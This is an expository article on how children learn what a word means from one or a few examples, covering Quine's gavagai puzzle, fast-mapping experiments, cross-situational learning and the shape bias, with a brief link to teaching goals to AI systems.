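# Learning what a label means from one example: children's word-learning biases, neural networks, and teaching goals to AI

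## Why does one labelled example leave the meaning open?

Word learning is the part of language acquisition in which a learner connects words with their meanings. In early childhood, much of it starts from examples. An adult holds up a cup and says "cup", and the child soon uses the word for other cups, which nobody has named. A single example fits a vast number of meanings, yet children often settle on the right one after hearing a word once or a few times. Philosophers and developmental psychologists have worked on this puzzle for decades. It now matters in artificial intelligence (AI) too, where people would like to teach a machine a new category or goal from a few examples.

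Children have to learn words quickly. Literate adults know between 30,000 and 60,000 words, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so a child must pick up at least a handful a day. Estimates for the preschool years run as high as nine a day, but Samuelson and McMurray caution in *What does it take to learn a word?* that such figures are usually based on the simplest tests of whether a child knows a word.

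### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. That guess is natural, but many other meanings would fit. The word might be this one animal's name, or it might mean "animal", "white" or "fur". Samuelson and McMurray, retelling the story for psychologists, add "hopping", "dinner" and "get it!". Quine himself suggested stranger meanings, such as undetached parts of rabbits or brief stages in a rabbit's life.

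Further questions can eliminate some of these rival meanings. Quine supposes that the language has separate words for animals, white things and rabbits. Speakers volunteer one word at a time, so a linguist who only listened might never hear two of these words used for the same scene and couldn't tell that they overlap. The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in well-chosen situations. If the speaker says yes to a brown rabbit, the word doesn't mean "white", and if the speaker says no to a goat, it doesn't mean "animal".

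No test of this kind rules out "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a part of a rabbit and a stage of a rabbit, so pointing to one is pointing to all of them. The linguist might touch the ear, then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but this requires knowing which local phrase means "the same as". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine answers that the phrase might just as well mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case a yes fits the rabbit-part reading. Not everyone accepts this. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, mentions counterexamples proposed by the philosophers Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor, which have been debated since.

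Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation of "gavagai" is correct, because a speaker's behaviour fits several translations and nothing beyond behaviour makes one of them right. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence leaves every scientific theory open in this way, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation is worse off, because rival translations would remain even if we knew the whole truth about nature. He did not think that this stops people from translating. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his position is that translators have good practical reasons to prefer "rabbit".

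Psychologists don't need to settle that dispute. A child who took "rabbit" to mean undetached rabbit parts would still use the word in the right situations, so no one would notice, but a child who took it to mean "animal" would misapply it to the next cat they saw. The practical problem is to explain how children so often avoid the second kind of mistake before later experience would expose it. Papers on word learning commonly open with "gavagai" to introduce this problem. Wojcik, Zettersten and Benitez (2022) find that ironic in *The map trap*, because they read Quine as using the example to show that perfectly shared reference is impossible and that communication therefore does not need it.

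### Selecting, extending, retaining

Learning a word quickly involves at least three tasks, and a child can succeed at one and fail at another. *Referent selection* means picking out, on the spot, the thing that a new word refers to, such as a rabbit rather than the dog beside it. *Extending* the word means applying it to new things. The *extension* of a word or concept is the set of things it applies to, so the child has to learn to use "rabbit" for rabbits that nobody has labelled but not for cats. *Retention* means remembering the link between word and thing after a delay. In *Investigating the relationship between fast mapping, retention, and generalisation of words*, Hartley, Bird and Monaghan studied all three together in autistic and typically developing children, reasoning that identifying what a new word means is not the same as learning it. Samuelson and McMurray report that two-year-olds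 are very good at choosing the right object when they hear a new word, but perform at chance on the same words five minutes later.

Selection is probably easier than Quine's scene suggests. Researchers who fitted toddlers with head-mounted cameras found that the children often had only one or two objects in view when someone named one, partly because toddlers have short arms and hold things close. Parents also tend to name whatever the child is already looking at. Samuelson and McMurray conclude that the child faces much less ambiguity than Quine assumed, which seems right for selection. These findings help much less with extension. Even if a rabbit fills the child's whole field of view, the child can't tell from this whether the word also covers hares, guinea pigs, or everything with fur.

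Even if the learner knows the referent, there is still a set of *candidate meanings*, the concepts that the label could stand for given what the learner has seen. Speaking of "the" extension of a word is also a simplification. "Chicken" refers to both a food and a farm animal, as Wojcik and colleagues point out, and "uh oh", which English-speaking children learn very early, may have no definable referent. Even the easy case, a plain noun with one fixed extension, is hard.

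### A count with four features

We can count the possible meanings of a word exactly in a toy world where objects differ only in whether they are round, red, large and wooden. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of object. Here we treat a concept as the set of kinds it applies to, which we can write as a list with a yes or a no beside each of the 16 kinds. Two choices for each kind make 2^16 = 65,536 lists. Most describe awkward concepts, such as "large red things, plus small wooden ones unless they are round", but a word could mean any of them.

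A teacher now holds up a large red wooden ball and says "dax". The example shows that the word applies to this kind of object, but not whether it applies to the other 15 kinds, so 2^15 = 32,768 possible concepts remain, half the original number.

Exactly half of the surviving concepts also cover a blue ball that is otherwise just like the first. Marking that kind as a yes leaves 14 entries free, which gives 2^14 = 16,384 concepts. The same calculation applies to all 15 kinds other than the labelled one, including a small blue plastic cube, which shares none of the four features with the first ball. A learner who gives the surviving concepts equal weight therefore has no more reason to call the blue ball a dax than to call the cube one.

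With more examples, this learner can memorise more labels, but it still has no basis for predicting the label of a new kind. Each label for a new kind halves the number of concepts that fit the labels so far, and exactly half of the remaining concepts include any given unlabelled kind. After 15 labels, two concepts remain, and they differ only on the sixteenth kind.

One example leaves fewer possible meanings when the learner considers fewer concepts. Suppose the learner considers only conjunctions of features, such as "red and wooden". The concept must include the ball, so each of the ball's four features is either required or irrelevant, and 2^4 = 16 concepts fit. They range from "large, red, wooden and round", which covers one kind of object, to the empty requirement, which covers everything. Resemblance to the ball now matters, since the blue ball falls under 8 of the 16 concepts and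 the cube falls under only the empty requirement. If the learner considers only single features, 4 concepts fit the example. If the learner considers only shape, "round things" is the only concept that fits, and the learner can classify every object after one example.

| Concepts the learner considers | In all | Left after one example | Of these, covering the blue ball | Covering the small blue plastic cube |
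|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any set of kinds | 65,536 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Conjunctions of features | 81 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Single features | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Shape only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Real objects differ in far more than four ways. With 20 yes/no features there are about a million kinds of object, and the number of possible concepts has more than 315,000 digits. Even if we allow only conjunctions, over a million of them fit a single example, so a mild restriction that works well in the toy world still leaves many possible meanings in a larger one. Some theorists would start from a much shorter list because they think few concepts are ever candidates for words. Quine's undetached parts don't add to these totals, because for each concept we list only a yes or a no for each object shown, and "dax" and "undetached part of a dax" produce the same list.

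### Bias, and whose

The teacher gave the same example in every row of the table, so the difference between 32,768 candidates and 1 came entirely from the learner. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same examples equally well. Machine learning researchers have used "bias" in this sense since at least 1980, when Mitchell defined it, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than strict consistency with the examples. A bias in this sense is not a fault, and it need not rule anything out. A learner could treat all 32,768 concepts as possible but find "round things" more plausible than the arbitrary lists, and this would be enough to favour the blue ball over the cube. A learner with no preferences could not choose among the concepts that fit, so any child or machine that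 generalises from examples has some bias.

The count shows that children must have biases, but not which ones or where they come from. According to Samuelson and McMurray, the most widely accepted answer for many years was that children bring specialised and perhaps innate knowledge to the task, such as an assumption that a new word names a whole object. Samuelson and McMurray themselves favour general processes of attention and memory, such as a toddler's attraction to whatever is newest in the room. Both would count as inductive biases as defined here, because each leads the child to one meaning when the evidence allows several.

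A strong bias is also a risk. Suppose the teacher meant "wooden" by "dax", but the learner goes by shape. The learner confidently settles on one concept and misclassifies 8 of the 15 kinds the teacher did not show, slightly more than the 7.5 expected from tossing a coin for each. Or suppose the teacher meant "round or red". No conjunction picks out exactly those objects, so a learner that considers only conjunctions will never arrive at that meaning, however many examples the teacher provides. It is easy to build a learner that reaches a conclusion from one example, but hard to get it to reach the one the teacher intended, because the learner's preferences have to match the teacher's.

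Quine noticed that his linguist, in taking "gavagai" to mean a whole, enduring rabbit, assumes that the speaker is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. This assumption is usually safe between people, because children learn from adults who were once children and presumably found the same things worth naming.

A person who shows an AI system what to do is in the teacher's position, because the actions shown usually fit other goals besides the intended one. Which goal the system pursues in a new situation depends on its inductive biases, which may differ from a person's because the system did not grow up as a human child.

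## How much do children learn from a single exposure to a word?

Much of what psychologists believe about learning a word from one exposure goes back to *Acquiring a Single New Word* (Carey and Bartlett, 1978), a study that began during snack time at a nursery school. Teachers used an unfamiliar colour word in an ordinary request. The teacher pointed out two trays, one red and one olive green, and asked a child to fetch one: "Not the red one, the chromium one." Nobody told the child that this was a lesson. The contrast with "red" showed that "chromium" was a colour word and also which tray the teacher wanted. A child could choose correctly just by avoiding the red tray, without attending to the new word, although in a pilot run most children checked with something like "You mean this one?"

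Nineteen children took part, with an average age of three and a half. Seven to ten days after the request, a researcher showed each child nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Eight of the 19 chose olive. That is more than the one in nine expected from blind guessing, but children may have picked olive because it looked odd beside colours like red and yellow. Six of the 20 children in a control group who had never heard the word also chose olive, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

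Other tests gave hints of learning. The researcher asked whether various words, including "chromium" and the nonsense word "tearval", were colours. Only eight children could do this task, and four of them accepted "chromium" and rejected "tearval". When the researcher asked for the name of the olive colour, one child said "crum".

Ten weeks after the first test, the children heard "chromium" from their teachers twice more, and the researcher tested them again. By then they differed reliably from a control group in how they named olive. Eight of the 19 had still learned nothing that the tests could detect, and only one had learned the word, which colour it named and that it was a colour word. Two children had decided that "chromium" was another word for green, including one who had got everything right at the first test.

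Carey and Bartlett called the first phase *fast mapping*, in which a child forms a first, often partial, link between a word and a meaning after one or very few exposures. They called the longer process that builds on it "extended mapping". They concluded that half the children had picked up something from a single experience. That seems generous, since after one exposure the group did not differ reliably from controls in choosing or naming olive. Their data better support partial learning than learning from one exposure.

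Prior knowledge also mattered, because a brief encounter with "chromium" can help only a child who already has some idea of what a colour word is. Contrary to what Carey and Bartlett expected, children who knew four colour words or fewer did as well as children who knew nine or more. But Carey and Bartlett cite a dissertation by Rice (1978) on 11 children of about the same age who knew no colour words. These children needed 85 trials on average before they could answer "red" for red objects. When Rice then taught them to tell red from green, four of them still couldn't after 1,000 trials.

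### Words and facts

Markson and Bloom (1997) introduced children to a single new word and found that they still knew it a month later, according to *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds* (Spiegel and Halberda, 2011). Markson and Bloom also taught children a new fact about an object, and the children learned the fact as well as they learned the word. If this is right, the mechanism that lets children remember a word after a brief encounter is probably not specific to words.

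Children do extend an object's name to other objects more readily than they extend some facts about it. If one object is called a modi, other objects of its kind are modis too, but if somebody's uncle gave it to them, the others need not have come from the uncle. In a later experiment with 61 three- and four-year-olds, children who had learned an object's name were more likely to extend it systematically to other members of the category than children who had heard about the uncle were to extend that fact. A third group, told that the object came "from a place called Modi", also extended what they had heard more than the uncle group did. It looks as though children consider whether information applies to a kind of thing or only to one object, and treat names as applying to kinds.

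### Right choice, poor memory

Younger children do much worse when they meet several new words and have to work out for themselves what each one refers to. In the usual task, a researcher puts an unfamiliar object next to familiar ones and asks for "the dax". Children tend to pick the unfamiliar object, which is called the *mutual exclusivity effect*. Its cause is disputed. In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, Horst and Samuelson (2008) ran four experiments to find out why two-year-olds who pick the correct object for several new names remember so few of those names five minutes later. The children retained names only when the researcher also named the chosen object directly, and even then only the first four names of the session.

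Bion, Borovsky and Fernald (2013), in *Fast mapping, slow learning*, measured the two skills at different ages by tracking where children looked. Each child saw two pictures and heard a sentence naming one of them. To test selection, the researchers paired a new object with a familiar one and used a new word. To test memory, they then showed the two new objects side by side and named one. The scores below are the share of looking time spent on the correct picture. A child who didn't know which picture was correct would average 0.50.

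| Age | Children | Familiar words | Selecting the new object | Remembering the new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 22 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 24 months | 25 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 30 months | 20 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The 18-month-olds were at chance on both tasks with new words. The two-year-olds succeeded at selecting but not at remembering, and the 30-month-olds' result for remembering was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Learning was easier here than from a single exposure, because each child heard each of the two new words four times and the memory test came only minutes later.

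Eighteen-month-olds can learn words when the scene is simpler. In a first experiment, Bion and colleagues showed each new object alone while naming it, and 18 children of that age later scored 0.59, the same as the 30-month-olds who had to rule out a familiar object. When a familiar object was also present, children who looked longer at the new object on first hearing its name tended to remember the name better, even after accounting for age and vocabulary. But some children who already said hundreds of words showed no sign of selecting by exclusion, so they must have learned those words in some other way.

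The month-long memory that Markson and Bloom reported need not contradict this. They taught a single word, whereas Horst and Samuelson's toddlers had to keep several apart. Memory aids in Markson and Bloom's lesson probably also helped. When Vlach and Sandhofer (2012) removed aids that earlier experiments had included, children retained little over time.

Older children have this problem too. *Where's the Advantage?* (Bredemann and Vlach, 2021) tested 39 preschoolers who were nearly four on average. Each child saw a new object beside a familiar one, such as a key, and heard a new word. The child then saw the same new object beside another familiar one and heard a second new word. Children matched the first word to the new object 79% of the time, where chance was 50%. They did so only 58% of the time for the second word, when the object already had a name, which was not reliably above chance.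 Five minutes later, when asked to find the object among three, they succeeded on 46% of trials with first words and 43% with second words, where chance was 33%.

Bredemann and Vlach conclude that children forgot words faster when they had mapped them by exclusion, since performance fell by 33 points on those words and by about 14 on the second words. The difference is less striking than it sounds, because performance on the second words started close to chance and had little room to fall. In one condition of a second experiment, where the second word came later in the session, children matched it to the new object 77% of the time and showed no reliable difference in forgetting between the two kinds of word.

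Even the 46% may overstate what the children remembered. The three objects at test were the right one, a familiar one and one the child had never seen. A child who had forgotten everything could again rule out the familiar object because it already had a name, and would then pick the right one half the time by guessing between the other two. It is safer to conclude that choosing by exclusion gave the children no lasting advantage.

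Horst and Samuelson explain the gap between choosing a word's referent and remembering it by competition on two timescales. The objects in view compete briefly to be the referent, while the links between names and objects compete over the whole session. A link that wins on one trial may still be too weak to last against the other links. If so, children must do most of their learning over further encounters with the word.

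### What happens at the next encounter

Two main accounts describe how those encounters add up. In the first, the learner gathers statistics across situations. For example, a child hears "toma" and "pell" while looking at a shoe and a cup, and later hears "toma" and "rin" while looking at a shoe and a bird. Neither scene alone shows what "toma" means, but only the shoe appears in both. Yu and Smith (2007) showed adults a series of scenes like this, each with two to four words and as many pictures, and the adults later matched words to pictures well above chance. Smith and Yu (2008) found the same ability in infants. Many researchers took these results to show that learners keep track of several candidate meanings and gradually strengthen the right one.

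The second account needs much less memory. The learner makes one guess, keeps it if the next scene fits, and otherwise drops it and guesses again. Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013), in *Propose but verify*, point out that Yu and Smith scored people only at the end, when both kinds of learner would have done well. Even a smooth learning curve would not distinguish the two accounts. Suppose each scene has five pictures, and learners guess at random, keep a right guess for good and always drop a wrong one. The share of correct answers on the nth encounter is then 1 − (4/5)^n, which gives 20%, 36%, 49%, 59% and 67% over five encounters. The group's score rises gradually even though each learner learns the word in one step.

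The two accounts make different predictions about what follows a wrong guess. Someone who kept other candidates in mind should do better than chance next time, while someone who kept only the failed guess should not. Trueswell and colleagues tested this on 15 students, who met 12 nonsense words five times each, always with five pictures on the screen. After a wrong guess, the students were right about one time in five, as expected by chance. They didn't look more at the right picture either, so their eye movements showed no sign of a memory missing from their choices. Two further experiments, in which some displays had only two pictures, also found no evidence that people kept the alternative in mind.

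Medina and colleagues (2011) found much the same with real scenes. They showed adults silent videos of parents talking to toddlers, with a nonsense word in place of the word the parent had used. People who guessed wrongly on one clip were right about the next one 11% of the time, compared with 9% for people who saw that clip without an earlier one. On this view, learners can pick up a word from a single clear scene but learn almost nothing from a series of unclear ones.

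More recent work suggests that second claim is too strong. Yurovsky and colleagues (2013) filmed naming events from an onlooker's viewpoint and through cameras on toddlers' heads. Adults who watched several ambiguous scenes improved from one to the next only if they saw the toddler's view.

Schoener, Johnson and Suanda (2025), in *Learning Partial Word Meanings From Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events*, used pages from children's picture books with the text removed. People who saw one page on its own guessed the missing noun only 4% of the time on average. Sixty adults then saw nine of these pages for each of eight nouns, with a nonsense word above each page, and named the noun correctly on 56% of tests. Someone who had a 4% chance of guessing right on each page, and kept the first right guess, would be correct only about a third of the time after nine pages. This suggests that people carried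 useful information from page to page. However, the task made remembering easier by showing the nine pages for a word one after another, whereas in Trueswell and colleagues' experiment, 11 other words came between one encounter with a word and the next.

Schoener and colleagues were most interested in the people who named the wrong noun. Before each attempt, participants also had to choose which of two new pages was more likely to contain the word, and those who then got the noun wrong had still chosen the right page 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Someone who thinks the word for "apple" means "fruit" fails a test of the exact meaning but can still recognise a likely page. A person with a single guess that was nearly right would show this pattern too, so the result doesn't decide between the two accounts. It does mean that experiments that count only exact answers, as Medina and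 colleagues' did, miss some of what people learn.

Nearly all the evidence in this dispute comes from adults who already had the concepts and only had to find the matching word, while a toddler may have to learn both the concept and the word.

### How much "from one example" can mean

Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, notes that young children are surprisingly accurate about both what the speaker is referring to and the whole category that the word covers. So it is fair to read "learning a word from one example" as quickly finding the referent and forming a rough idea of the meaning. Whether the child still remembers the word a week later depends on the child's age, how many other words were introduced with it, and how clearly the speaker named the thing.

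Even a word that the child remembers may take years to reach its adult meaning. In *Beyond Fast Mapping*, Carey (2011) attributes the delay partly to the many possible meanings the child has to search through, and partly to the child sometimes lacking the concepts needed to build the right one. When those concepts are missing, more examples of the word won't be enough until the child's concepts change. Children do not use even an everyday noun like "bottle" quite as adults do until early adolescence (Ameel and colleagues, 2008, cited by Schoener and colleagues).

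## Which other things does a child think a new noun covers?

A child who has worked out which object "dax" refers to still has to decide what else is a dax. In the toy world of round, red, large and wooden things, a learner that considered only shape could settle this after one example. Young children tend to extend a new noun to things of the same shape more than to things of the same colour, size or material, which psychologists call the *shape bias*. Plenty of evidence shows that the bias exists, but researchers agree much less about how strong it is and where it comes from.

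### Whole objects and kinds

Two broader assumptions would narrow the possible meanings of a new word. Under the *whole-object assumption*, a child who hears a new word for a cup takes it to name the whole cup, not the handle, the colour or the clay. Under the *taxonomic assumption*, the child extends the word to things of the same kind, not to things that merely go with a cup, such as tea. *The whole-object, taxonomic, and mutual exclusivity assumptions as initial constraints* (Markman, 1991) reviews evidence that children rely on both assumptions when they first guess what a word means.

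The taxonomic assumption is surprising because young children, left to themselves, often group things that belong to the same event, such as scissors and paper. *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning* (Cimpian and Markman, 2005) describes how Markman and Hutchinson (1984) tested whether a new word changes this. The researchers showed preschoolers an object such as a cow. Half the children heard a name for it in "puppet language", such as "dax", and the other half heard no name. The children then chose between a pig and some milk. They picked the pig more often when asked for "another dax" than when asked for "another one". The nonsense word contained no information about cows, so the children must have had some expectation about what words in general refer to.

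However, a pig also looks more like a cow than milk does, so a child who thought "dax" meant "cow-shaped thing" would have passed the test too.

Even a child who makes both assumptions still has many possible meanings to choose from. Soja (1987), in *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, points out that "cup" could still mean "kitchen equipment" or "ceramic things". The child also can't tell from these assumptions whether a word for a poodle means "poodle", "dog" or "animal". *Children's hypotheses about word meanings* reports that preschoolers favoured the everyday middle level, such as "dog", only when they could translate the new word into a familiar one.

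The whole-object assumption may not be innate. Aslin and Wang (2021) discuss the possibility that children learn it because words for properties are less frequent than words for everyday objects.

### The standard test

Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) introduced the term "shape bias" in *The importance of shape in early lexical learning*. In the usual form of their test, a researcher shows a child an unfamiliar object and says "This is a dax," and the child then decides which other objects have the same name (Colunga and Smith, 2003, *The emergence of abstract ideas*). One of these objects might match the first in shape only and another in material only. Because the object and the word are both new, the child has to rely on a general expectation about names.

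According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, Landau and colleagues found the bias in two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults. It was fragile in the two-year-olds, who chose at chance when the alternative was an intact object of the same material.

Children also rely on shape less when asked which objects are similar than when asked which share a name. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) summarises later experiments by Landau and her colleagues, which found that by the age of three, children extend a new noun for an object by shape but a new adjective by colour or texture. In Soja's thesis, children who had handled a heavy object and had to guess which of two others was heavy chose by material. Children can evidently use material when it matters, so the shape bias is not an inability to notice other properties.

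Names for substances need a different rule, since a heap of sand is still sand after someone flattens it. Quine had suggested that children learn to distinguish objects from substances through grammar, for example by hearing "a cup" but "some sand". In *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) tested this with two-year-olds, most of whom had learned little of that grammar.

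In the object trials, a researcher named an object, such as a copper plumbing fitting, and then offered a choice between the same fitting in plastic and loose pieces of copper. In the substance trials, the researcher named a substance, such as a pile of hair gel, and offered a choice between more gel in a different arrangement and hand cream in the gel's original arrangement. In the second experiment, two-year-olds chose the match in shape 89% of the time for objects but 32% of the time for substances. At two and a half, the figures were 91% and 16%.

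The researchers deliberately gave the substances more elaborate shapes than the objects, and adult judges agreed that the substances' shapes were more complex. So the children weren't simply going by whichever feature stood out most. Hearing "a blicket" or "some stad" instead of the neutral "my blicket" made no reliable difference, and two-year-olds with better grammar did no better. This is good evidence against the idea that grammar has to come first.

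The 91% result is weaker evidence for a shape bias, because the alternative on every object trial was a set of broken pieces. Children who heard no name and just chose an item to play with also preferred the whole object 65% of the time. In an earlier experiment, Soja used an intact object as the alternative, and children of two and a half chose by shape 73% of the time. Some of the 91% therefore probably reflects the whole-object assumption.

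### What the studies show together

Samah Abdelrahim and Michael Frank combined decades of such experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They presented *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* at a conference in 2024 and later expanded it into a full article. The article covers 486 effect sizes from 71 papers, drawn from experiments that included children aged five or younger. The pooled effect was d = 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.74).

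In a forced-choice test, d is the average child's share of shape choices minus the share expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation between children. If children's scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.55 means that about 71% of children choose shape more often than chance, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The tendency is clear, but many children don't show it in any given test.

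The individual results vary widely. Abdelrahim and Frank's measure of heterogeneity was 0.95, meaning that about 95% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Some experiments used non-solid substances, for which nobody expects a shape bias, but leaving these out raised the average only to 0.60 and didn't reduce the heterogeneity.

The confidence interval is for the average effect, and the result of a single experiment could fall well outside it. For solid objects and speakers of Indo-European languages, the model's estimated average is 0.63, but the true effects of different papers have a standard deviation of about 0.72. If those effects follow a bell curve, roughly one paper in five would have a true effect of zero or below. It therefore makes little sense to give a single strength for the shape bias without saying which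 objects and which question the researchers used.

Abdelrahim and Frank also checked whether the bias grows with age. Across the 71 papers, a model with the same effect at every age did as well as any model that included age. This differs from the usual account, in which the bias appears at around two and strengthens as children learn more words. Colunga and Smith also say that the difference in how children treat solids and non-solids grows between 18 and 36 months.

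This result doesn't rule out that the bias grows with age. Only about 12% of the data came from children under two, so the analysis could easily have missed the bias emerging. Researchers also adapt their tasks to the age group, and an easier test for younger children could hide a real change. But the result does undermine the practice of comparing results for two-year-olds from one laboratory with results for four-year-olds from another and attributing the difference to development.

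Of the 486 effect sizes, 405 came from English. The average effect was 0.23 smaller for children who spoke non-Indo-European languages, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). That group combined Japanese, Mandarin and Tsimane', a language of the Bolivian lowlands, so even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret. So far, the shape bias is well supported for children who speak English, but there is much less evidence about children who speak other languages.

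Finally, smaller studies tended to report larger effects, perhaps because researchers published small studies mainly when they found an effect. Small studies may instead have used more sensitive methods, but the true average may well be below 0.55. Kucker and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation*, review three decades of work and call the bias reliable and robust. The evidence seems to support this for the bias's existence more than for its size.

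### Teaching toddlers to use shape

Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tried to create the shape bias in children too young to show it. They recruited 16 children aged 17 months and trained eight of them in weekly play sessions for seven weeks. These eight learned four invented names, such as "wif", each for two objects that shared a shape but differed in colour, texture and size. An adult played with each pair for five minutes and named each object at least ten times. Halfway through the five minutes, the adult brought out an object of another shape, said it was *not* a wif, for example, and put it away. The other eight children only took the tests.

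The researchers proposed that a child first learns that this ball is called "ball" and this cup is called "cup". The child then notices that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped, which is enough to recognise new balls and cups. From several such categories, the child can conclude more generally that objects are named by shape. This conclusion is an *overhypothesis*, a learned generalisation about how a whole class of words works. It would let the child extend an unfamiliar name to new objects after one example.

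The first experiment's results fitted this, but parents of trained children might have started teaching them more words at home. Smith and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 24 children in three groups, who all came in for six weekly sessions. One group had the original training, another heard names for sets that shared a colour or a texture, and the third played with the shape-based sets without hearing names. In both experiments the children then chose among three objects, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

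| Training | Extended names in the trained sets by the property those sets shared | Extended new names for new objects by shape |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: names for shape-based sets | 88% | 70% |
| Experiment 1: none | 36% | 34% |
| Experiment 2: names for shape-based sets | 66% | 65% |
| Experiment 2: names for colour- and texture-based sets | 67% | 34% |
| Experiment 2: shape-based sets without names | 62% | 32% |

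Every trained group learned what its own sets had in common, but only children who had heard names for shape-based sets went on to use shape for new names and new objects.

The training also seemed to help children learn more object names at home. Over eight weeks in the first experiment, parents reported that trained children gained an average of 41 object names, compared with 14 for untrained children. The two groups gained other kinds of words at similar rates, so it is less likely that parents of trained children were simply teaching them more words of every kind. In the second experiment, children who received the original training again gained more object names than the other groups.

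That is a remarkable gain from two hours and twenty minutes of play, but there are reasons to be careful. Each group had only eight children, so a few who happened to be entering a period of rapid word learning could change its average considerably. The gap in the first experiment was about 1.7 standard deviations, and small studies that find large effects often overestimate them. Parents supplied the vocabulary counts, and those in the first experiment's trained group had watched the lessons. The second experiment makes it much more believable that shape-based naming taught the children to use shape, but how much the training helps outside the laboratory remains uncertain.

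In *Shape and the first hundred nouns*, Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith (2004) tested eight children every three weeks, starting when each said fewer than 25 nouns. The children relied more on shape as their vocabularies grew, but this correlation can't show which caused which. Children who extend particular names by shape don't automatically do the same with new names. In *Late Talkers can generalise trained labels by object shape similarities*, Zuniga-Montanez and Krott (2024) found that children with delayed vocabularies used shape to extend names they had been taught, but not unfamiliar names.

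### A habit of attention or a clue to kind?

Smith and her colleagues think that children attend to shape out of habit. Most of the early nouns that English-speaking children learn for solid objects name things of similar shape, with a few exceptions such as "soap". Once a child has learned enough of these nouns, hearing a new one draws the child's attention to shape. On this view, the child can do this without any idea of what a kind is.

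Diesendruck and Bloom (2003), in *How specific is the shape bias?*, dispute this. They argue that children take a name to refer to a kind of thing and use an object's shape as a clue to its kind. For example, a cup's shape usually indicates its use better than its colour does.

The two explanations make different predictions when children are asked about kinds without hearing a new name. Diesendruck and Bloom found that three-year-olds relied on shape both when they extended a name and when they chose an object of the same kind. The children also relied on shape when they generalized properties relevant to category membership, and a further study repeated the main result with two-year-olds. This also fits the finding that children use shape less when asked what is similar. Two things can be similar in many ways without being the same kind of thing, so that question gives a child less reason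 to use shape.

Infants seem to treat names as clues to hidden properties before they have learned many nouns. In one experiment, 10-month-olds expected two objects to make different sounds if they had heard different names for them, and the same sound if they had heard one name for both, whatever the objects looked like. The habit is harder to defend as an explanation for infants than for two-year-olds, who already know many nouns. The two-year-olds may have applied the habit to questions that sound like naming, or they may have named the objects silently.

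There is similar evidence from older children. In an experiment by Booth and Waxman (2002), cited by Cimpian and Markman, three-year-olds categorised identical-looking objects as animals or artefacts depending on how the researchers described them. In *Early word-learning entails reference, not merely associations*, Waxman and Gelman (2009) argue more generally that infants link words to concepts as well as to what they perceive.

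But the training study also poses a problem for the view that shape is a clue to kind. Untrained 17-month-olds did not use shape to extend names, so if they already understood that names pick out kinds, they had yet to learn that shape is a good guide to kind. Playing with shape-based sets without hearing names for them did not teach them this. Perhaps the children inferred from the names that each set was a kind, and then learned from the training how to recognise kinds. Smith and colleagues' results fit that explanation as well as their own.

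Most plausibly, children learn to rely on shape, and by two or three they use it at least partly as evidence of what kind of thing an object is. Children may differ in how much they use shape this way. *Attentional Learning Helps Language Acquisition Take Shape for Atypically Developing Children* (2015) reports that typically developing children chose by shape whether a researcher named an object or only described it. Autistic children with stronger language skills, and children with other developmental disorders, did so only when they heard a name. A learned link between names and shape would explain this second pattern well, but not why typically developing children used shape without a name.

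Comparing cultures could help show whether the shape bias comes from vocabulary or from experience with objects. It should differ between languages where the nouns children learn first work differently if it comes from vocabulary, and depend on what people have around them if it comes from experience. Shape is especially useful for identifying manufactured things, since hammers come in many colours but share a shape, whereas plants of one kind vary more in their details.

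Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022) found a weaker shape bias among the Tsimane', who have relatively few manufactured objects, than among English speakers in an industrialised society. That fits the idea that the bias comes from experience with objects, although the groups also differ in language, schooling and much else. FORRT, an organisation that catalogues replications, lists one partial replication and records its outcome as mixed. American adults matched by shape overall, but the result depended on which object they saw first. The replication included no Tsimane' participants, so it could not test the difference between the groups.

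The findings on Mandarin and Japanese speakers are just as hard to interpret. Subrahmanyam and Chen (2006) found that three-year-olds extended names by shape whether they spoke English or Mandarin. Among four-year-olds and adults, English speakers still used shape, but Mandarin speakers used material. Imai and Gentner (1997) found that Japanese children relied on shape for complex objects but less so for simple ones.

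One proposal is that English grammar strengthens the bias by marking countable things with "a", which Japanese and Mandarin do not do in the same way. But the two-year-olds in Soja and colleagues' experiments distinguished objects from substances without help from that grammar, so it can at most adjust a distinction children already make. Vocabulary may not explain the difference between languages either. In a separate 2024 study, Abdelrahim and Frank report that the statistics of early nouns vary only to a limited extent between languages. If so, a bias learned from those nouns should also be similar across languages.

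### Where shape gives the wrong answer

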